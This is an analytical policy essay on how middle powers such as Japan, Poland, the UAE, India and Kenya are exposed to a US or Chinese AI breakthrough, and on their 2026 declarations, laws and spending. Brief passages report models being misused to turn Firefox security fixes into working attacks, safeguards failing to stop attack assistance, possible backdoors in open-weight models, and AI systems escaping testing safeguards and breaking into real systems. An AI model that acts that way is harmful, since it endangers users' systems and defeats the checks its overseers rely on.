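The gain from cheap AI lasts only as long as somebody provides it. In spring 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from extending Mythos Preview to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to ORF Middle East. Open-weight models are a substitute in such cases, but their developers could stop publishing too. Leicht points out that China has been behind in both models and computing power, and so has had no realistic way to restrict AI exports as the United States does. China may be sharing its models because it is behind.

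Open-weight models would then protect non-aligned states much better against an American breakthrough than against a Chinese one, because China would have less reason to give its best work away if it took the lead. But the United States would then be the follower, and American companies might publish more to keep foreign customers. Non-aligned states can therefore hope for good terms from whichever country is behind, as long as it is close enough to the leader to offer something useful.

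Publication might also stop because of misuse. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from helping with attacks. Leicht expects that if such misuse became harmful enough, even China might have to restrict its models. Misuse also weakens the claim that a state without enemies has little to fear, because criminals can use the same cheap models against its banks.

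Models that a state has already downloaded would keep working, though they would gradually fall behind newer ones. ORF Middle East warns that they may also contain hidden flaws or backdoors, since developers publish the parameters but not the training data or methods. A state that adopts Chinese open-weight models therefore no longer depends on an American company's permission, but it does have to rely on the quality of a Chinese company's work.

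### Whether neutrality can last

Leicht thinks that neutrality is possible in his mercantilist world but not in one where both superpowers treat AI as a weapon. In that world, they would share their best models only with trusted partners, so a middle power would have to choose a patron and prove that it could guard the technology. In his mixed case, Washington restricts AI to protect its lead while Beijing sells it cheaply to win friends. A middle power would have to choose between costly access to frontier models and cheaper access to less advanced ones, and the cheaper choice could prove a mistake if the frontier later became essential to its security. The first half of 2026 looked most like the mixed case, though the American export programme is closer to the mercantilist one.

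Some states have already found it hard to stay neutral over hardware. G42, an Emirati AI company, gave up its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to examine foreign users of Chinese models as they once examined buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. However, models are much harder to police than chips because anyone can copy them.

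One reply is that the superpowers may need neutral states. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI systems will remain hard for outsiders to inspect, so whoever runs the audits and certification schemes will gain influence. Since neither the United States nor China can reliably verify the other's claims, technically capable "swing states" could broker between them. This is plausible for Singapore, which has the necessary experts and good relations with both countries. Few other non-aligned states have either the staff to test a frontier model or enough trust from both sides to be given access to one.

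The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* makes a more modest case for flexibility. It argues that depending too much on any one partner has become a strategic risk, and that middle powers need other arrangements alongside their alliances. A state could follow this advice without being strictly neutral. The UAE, for example, has signed Pax Silica's declarations but has not cut its economic ties with China.

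### Countries that export labour

Cheap AI may also destroy a country's main source of income. India exported about $224 billion of technology services in the year to March 2025, according to the industry association Nasscom, or nearly 6% of GDP. Losing a third of an export business that size would roughly cancel the 2% of GDP that the state in the worked example gained from cheap AI. Leicht warns that poor countries whose workers have moved into skilled digital jobs may be unlucky, because AI is likely to disrupt those jobs most. Countries that rely on manufacturing are not necessarily safer. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht discussed the risk that the United States would rebuild its own industry and leave out foreign suppliers. Bangladesh, which earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing, would also suffer badly if robots became able to sew garments.

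These countries would lose their customers whether the breakthrough came from a rival, a patron or neither. The most hopeful reply is that Indian companies know their clients' systems well and could sell AI installation and supervision. Other industries at home would also benefit from cheaper software. But these gains might not reach the people who lose out. Leicht and Ball warn that income may move from wages to the owners of capital, and from a country's own economy to the countries that build AI. A government cannot easily tax profits that companies earn abroad to help workers who have lost their jobs at home.

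### When the leader no longer needs its customers

A customer is safest when the supplier needs its money. Forethought imagines an American lead so large that the United States produces 99% of world GDP. All foreign customers together would account for the other 1%, so the United States would lose almost nothing by cutting off any of them. Those customers could not turn to a competitor, because no other supplier would be worth buying from. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts a similar situation once AI automates most AI research.

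The leader's aims could change as its power grew. Spain was Napoleon's ally when he deposed its royal family in 1808. The Spanish resisted with the help of a British army, but a non-aligned state that fell out with a dominant AI power might find nobody able to help it. As a fallback, Leicht suggests that countries without frontier AI work out what will remain scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and control some of it. Chile's copper may qualify, but it would protect Chile only as long as the leader preferred to buy the copper rather than seize it.

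Staying out of the contest would not protect anyone if the developer lost control of its AI, and opposing only one of the racing countries would do little good if the other kept racing. A non-aligned state could do more good by supporting limits that bind both, and might even supply inspectors both would accept.

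## Where the views part, tested on five states and on what governments did in 2026

The five views disagree about how large the leader's advantage would be and how long it would last, whether the leader could cut off customers before they found a substitute, whether other governments could trust its intentions, and whether it would share the gains.

The answer to the first question affects the rest. If the lead is short, customers still have substitutes and the leader's intentions matter mainly to countries it already has disputes with, but if the lead is large and lasts for years, everyone's safety depends on those intentions. People who expect a decisive advantage therefore tend to think every state is threatened, while people who expect followers to stay close tend to think most states are fairly safe. Much of the dispute is about how AI will develop, and less than one might expect is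 about how states behave.

### Five states and two breakthroughs

Japan, Poland, the UAE, India and Kenya have different relations with the two likely leaders, the United States and China. The United States is a patron of Japan, Poland and the UAE, and neither patron nor rival to India and Kenya. China is a rival of Japan and India, and neither patron nor rival to the other three. The comparison assumes a clear but not decisive lead, because a decisive lead would push almost every score to the maximum.

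The scores are an illustration made for this reference, and they are judgements, not measurements. They run from 0 (no added exposure) to 3 (severe exposure) on four factors:

- **Direct reach** is the harm the leader could do with its own cyber tools and armed forces, whatever it intends. Every state gets at least 2, because software travels easily. A state gets 3 if the leader has large forces on its territory, across its border or across a nearby sea.
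- **Economic dependence** is how much the state would suffer if it lost the leader's technology, goods or custom, or if the leader's companies took its markets.
- **Alliance position** starts at 1 for everyone, because no state could hold a much stronger leader to its promises. It rises by 1 if the leader is a rival, and by 1 if the state relies on the leader's main opponent for protection.
- **Regional conflict** is 0 if no local enemy stands to gain. It is 1 if hosting the leader's forces or data centres could make the state a target, 2 if a local enemy would probably get the leader's help, and 3 if the leader is itself a party to the dispute or the fighting has already reached such sites.

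Japan gets the maximum score for regional conflict with China because the two countries dispute the Senkaku Islands. Chinese hackers already reach Japan easily. In January 2025, Japan's National Police Agency linked a group called MirrorFace to some 200 attacks since 2019. Japan still buys more than half its rare earths from China, so it gets a 2 for dependence. It depends even more on the United States. By official figures, Japan's deficit in digital services passed ¥6 trillion in 2024, and much of that money went to American companies. About 55,000 American troops live in Japan, so American reach is also a 3, even if the troops are welcome.

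Poland's serious quarrel is with Russia, not China, but NATO's leaders in 2024 called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. Some twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and in December hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. A Chinese breakthrough could well make such attacks more effective, so Poland scores 2 for regional conflict. It scores only 1 for dependence on China, mainly because its factories supply German manufacturers that compete with Chinese ones. It scores 2 for dependence on the United States. Polish users also lost access to Anthropic's newest models in the June 2026 cut-off, but about three-quarters of Poland's exports go to other EU countries, so its income depends much less on American customers.

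An American breakthrough looks worse for the UAE than a Chinese one. The UAE needs American licences for its chips and is building its largest data centres with American companies, so its dependence on the United States scores 3. G42's removal of Chinese equipment has reduced the country's dependence on China to 1. Regional conflict scores 3 in the American case because Iran has already struck American-owned data centres on Emirati soil. In the Chinese case, the danger is that China would help Iran, which sold most of its exported oil to China before the 2026 war.

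India shares a disputed border with China, where a clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers, and it must also consider China's help for Pakistan. In 2022 the security company Recorded Future reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had targeted electricity control centres near that border. India's commerce ministry recorded more than $113 billion of imports from China in the year to March 2025, many of them components that Indian factories need. India depends even more on the United States, because American companies buy more than half of its software exports and could replace much of that work with AI.

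Kenya's main armed enemy is the Somali group al-Shabaab, a client of neither leader, so Kenya gets 0 for regional conflict in both cases. Hackers can still reach Kenya. Reuters reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent years inside Kenyan ministries' systems, apparently to learn about the country's ability to repay its debts. China denied the hacking. China is Kenya's largest source of imports and its largest government lender. Kenyans use American AI heavily (DataReportal found in 2025 that 42% of internet users over 16 had used ChatGPT in the past month), but few Kenyan industries rely on it yet, and open-weight models could do much of the same work.

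| State | Leader | Direct reach | Economic dependence | Alliance position | Regional conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| India | China | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Poland | China | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| UAE | China | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Kenya | China | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| UAE | United States | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Japan | United States | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
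| Poland | United States | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| India | United States | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Kenya | United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Weighting the factors equally favours none of the five views. Someone who thinks economic dependence matters most might count it three times, which raises the maximum from 12 to 18. The next table counts each factor three times in turn.

| Factor that counts three times | Chinese breakthrough | American breakthrough |
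|---|---|---|
| None | Japan 11, India 10, Poland 7, UAE 7, Kenya 5 | UAE 10, Japan 8, Poland 7, India 7, Kenya 4 |
| Direct reach | Japan 17, India 16, Poland 11, UAE 11, Kenya 9 | UAE 16, Japan 14, Poland 13, India 11, Kenya 8 |
| Economic dependence | Japan 15, India 14, Poland 9, UAE 9, Kenya 9 | UAE 16, Japan 14, India 13, Poland 11, Kenya 6 |
| Alliance position | Japan 17, India 14, Poland 11, UAE 11, Kenya 7 | UAE 12, Japan 10, Poland 9, India 9, Kenya 6 |
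| Regional conflict | Japan 17, India 16, Poland 11, UAE 11, Kenya 5 | UAE 16, Japan 10, Poland 9, India 9, Kenya 4 |

The order of the states hardly changes. Kenya rises to tie with Poland and the UAE in the Chinese case if dependence counts most, and India and Poland switch places in the American case, but Japan and the UAE stay at the top of their columns throughout.

The weights matter much more for which breakthrough a state should fear. Let w be the weight on economic dependence, with the other three factors at 1. For Japan and India, the Chinese total exceeds the American total by 4 − w, so both have more to fear from China unless dependence counts more than four times as much as each other factor. For Poland the difference is 1 − w, so the totals tie at equal weights, and any extra weight on dependence makes the American breakthrough the greater threat. If only dependence counted,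 four of the five states would be more exposed to the United States than to China. Changing a single Polish score by one point would also break the tie, so the tie is weak evidence that the two threats are equal.

The scores leave out shared gains, which distorts the UAE's position most. The UAE is so exposed to an American breakthrough partly because it has accepted so many American chips and data centres, which would also bring it more of the benefit. Its government evidently thinks the bargain is worthwhile. Kenya stands to gain and lose less than the others from either breakthrough.

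### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on AI. The full text and the official list of signatories are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want AI to stay under human control, and they make three requests:

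- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

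Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They also made no binding commitments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency or compulsory testing and does not set the thresholds it mentions. The statement also names no country as a danger.

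The last omission matters for balance-of-threat theory. Støre's stated worry was about companies, not a state that might pull ahead. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argues that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. The statement refers to AI systems that had escaped testing safeguards and broken into real systems. In the earlier risk model, these are worries about q (loss of control) and hardly at all about m (subjugation by the leader). A signature is therefore poor evidence of whether a government fears American or Chinese domination.

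The US government opposed the idea anyway. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Donald Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN audience that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new global bodies. According to the same article, many analysts expect an international standards body to achieve little without American and Chinese support.

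### Who signed

Norway and Finland's eighteen partners were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the UAE. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The official list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India or Poland.

China's neighbours were not unusually keen to sign, though they should have been if Walt's theory applied simply, with China as the threatening leader. The table counts signatories among several groups of states, excluding the United States and China.

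| Group | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 20 of 191 | 10% |
| Land neighbours of China | 1 of 14 | 7% |
| Land neighbours of Russia | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| NATO members | 11 of 31 | 35% |
| NATO members that border Russia | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Other NATO members | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| EU members | 8 of 27 | 30% |

Kazakhstan was the only land neighbour of China to sign. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, which face China across the sea, did not.

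Nearness to the two sponsors explains the pattern better than nearness to Russia, which is not a likely AI leader. Outside NATO, only Kazakhstan among Russia's seven other neighbours signed. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed, and these governments coordinate their diplomacy constantly. Støre also recruited by text message. According to Reporter.gr, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. A government that Støre did not text may have been just as worried as those that signed.

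Alliance with the United States fits somewhat better. Twelve of the twenty have a mutual-defence treaty with it (the eleven NATO members and Australia), and they signed even though Washington had shown no enthusiasm for global controls. But NATO members are mostly rich European democracies that often sign such texts together, so the alliance itself may have had little to do with their decision. Norway had joined the American-led Pax Silica four months earlier (Norwegian government, *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*, 2026), so a state can evidently support international oversight while tying itself more closely to American technology.

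Dependence cannot explain which states signed, because almost every state is dependent. Reporter.gr notes that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI, not hosts of the leading companies, but the 170 or so states that did not sign are consumers too. A finer measure of dependence might separate the two groups, though the scores for the five states don't suggest that it would. The UAE, which scores 3 for dependence on the United States, signed, as did Kenya, which scores 1. Japan and India also score 3 and did not sign.

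The scores as a whole predict signing no better. Japan and India, the two most exposed to a Chinese breakthrough, did not sign, while Kenya, the least exposed in both cases, did. The view that distant states have little to fear would not predict Kenya's or South Africa's signature either. But the statement promises wider access to expertise and warns against a growing gap between countries in the benefits of AI, and a government could sign for that promise without fearing anyone.

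States missing from the list had not necessarily refused to sign, since the sponsors left it open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Kosmo's *KI außer Kontrolle?* reports that Austria joined, and still names Japan and India among those that had not. Leaders from 31 countries attended a later online meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, including Romania's foreign minister, who called AI a priority for foreign and security policy. Britain was not a signatory in September, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his UN speech that Britain would lead on a global agreement. France had asked the Security Council to discuss AI.

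### A different list in Paris

Seven weeks later France gathered its own signatures. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The declaration is more detailed than the September call. Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing results that are not sensitive. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk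 and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

| State | September call (official list) | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
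| Japan | No | Yes |
| Poland | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | No |
| India | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No |

Japan did not become more exposed to an AI breakthrough between September and November, so its exposure cannot explain the change. The host and the wording are more likely reasons. Only five of the twenty September states signed in Paris. Three years earlier, Japan, India, Kenya, the UAE and many others had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI safety, according to the UK government. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026 at which all 193 UN members had a seat. Governments have had many chances to express concern, so we can infer little from which ones they took.

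Poland's absence from both lists may mean nothing, but it fits the country's circumstances. Russian hackers attack Poland regularly, which gives it good reason to want better defences before a treaty. When EU ministers discussed a global AI agreement on 1 December, Hungary's minister wanted the EU to initiate one. Poland's Dariusz Standerski stressed investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

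### What governments have put into law

A binding law brings a government more work and risk than a declaration, because officials have to enforce it, companies may leave, and Washington may object. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what middle powers had adopted by 30 July 2026, seven weeks before the September call. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosted a frontier developer by its definition, and codes individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

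| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in all four | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | about 75% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that make developers evaluate their models | 0 |

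The last finding makes the September call look less impressive. Its signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, but outside the EU, no government in the study had required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that governments had set up to evaluate models had the power to act on the results.

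These governments may not be worried enough to accept the burden of stricter law. Schwab and colleagues suggest instead that each must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A Kenyan law on how to train a model would not bind a company in California that could leave the Kenyan market. If this explanation is right, weak law reflects a lack of power, and we can learn little from it about fear. The EU's example supports this explanation, since the EU has by far the largest market of the twenty and is the one that has imposed the duty. So does the finding that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the sample. But a draft commits a government to little more than a declaration does until a parliament passes it and an official tries to enforce it.

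Even a strong law might protect only the country that passes it. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than data-protection rules were. A company can sell the same model everywhere but write full risk reports for Europe and disclose much less elsewhere. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that follows them will probably do so for every customer. If they are right, one large market could make everyone somewhat safer at its own expense, and smaller states could reasonably let it do so.

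None of these laws amounts to balancing against a leader. They apply to AI companies in general, and even strict enforcement would not stop the United States or China from pulling ahead of everybody else.

### What the public thinks

Opinion polls might show which populations feel threatened, whatever their governments sign. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI*. The median share who trusted the EU was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The survey covered Japan, Poland, India and Kenya, but not the UAE.

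The result suggests that people are wary of both leaders, and more wary of China. It fits the view that intentions matter, since the EU has no frontier developer and is the most trusted of the three. But trusting someone to regulate AI is different from feeling safe if they win the race. A person may think the United States regulates its companies badly and still prefer an American breakthrough to a Chinese one. People may also have trusted the EU simply because it passed a well-known AI law.

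Another Pew survey that year asked people which country posed the greatest threat to their own. In Japan they most often named China, in Poland Russia, and in India Pakistan, with China second. Each of the top answers is a neighbour that has fought or threatened the country concerned, as Walt would predict. However, the question was not about AI, and people might answer differently if asked about a technology that can reach them from anywhere.

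### Cheap and costly opposition

An act is good evidence that a government is willing to oppose a breakthrough only if an unwilling government probably wouldn't do it. Suppose half of all governments are willing to make real sacrifices and half are not. If 30% of the willing ones and 25% of the unwilling ones sign a declaration, a signature raises the chance that a government is willing from 50% to only 55%. If 30% of the willing and 3% of the unwilling do something that requires a real sacrifice, that act raises the chance to 91%. These figures are invented, but the declarations of 2026 are almost certainly closer to the first case, since even the companies they were meant to restrain signed one of them.

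Chatham House describes the September statement as "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising one. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, is harsher. He objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world treaty would take years, while the EU and the American government could already use existing laws to fine the companies billions. Enforcing those laws would be a much better test of the EU's resolve, because Washington would probably retaliate.

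Spending is more informative than signing agreements, though its purpose is often unclear. Japan announced in 2024 that it would put ¥10 trillion into chips and AI by 2030, roughly a quarter of 1% of its GDP each year. India's main AI programme, at about $1.2 billion over five years, is less than a hundredth of 1% of its GDP each year. Japan's spending might count as balancing against China, but a government that felt no threat could spend the same money to create jobs. Canada and Norway agreed in March 2026 to reduce "strategic technology dependencies" and to explore sharing computing power, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). Exploring costs almost nothing, so this agreement is closer to signing than to spending.

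Refusing to sell is more expensive. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, which in practice made it much harder for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced machines. This comes closest to a costly act against a possible Chinese AI breakthrough, and it came from the state with the highest score in the Chinese case. It is weaker evidence because Japan acted after American persuasion, and so may have been protecting its alliance as much as opposing China. Japan also lost less than it might have, because Chinese companies kept buying less advanced equipment and took about half of Japan's exports of such machines in early 2024.

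Some governments have also accepted Chinese retaliation. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal formula that might allow Japan to use force. China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood, and in January 2026 banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Takaichi did not withdraw the remark. The Netherlands, however, yielded in a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at the company. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. Neither dispute was about frontier AI. They suggest that a government will endure more retaliation over a nearby military danger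 than over control of a technology company, although two cases are weak evidence.

Resistance to the United States has mostly been weaker. Canada, which signed both declarations in 2026, dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India abolished its levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington. The EU held out longer. It fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million in December 2025, and kept its rules after the United States barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the country.

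These quarrels over taxes and online content are a reasonable guide to what Canada or India would do if Washington demanded that they stop supporting international control of frontier AI, though the sums were small compared with what an AI breakthrough might be worth. Canada gave way within a weekend to save its trade talks, and it would depend on the United States even more if American AI were far ahead.
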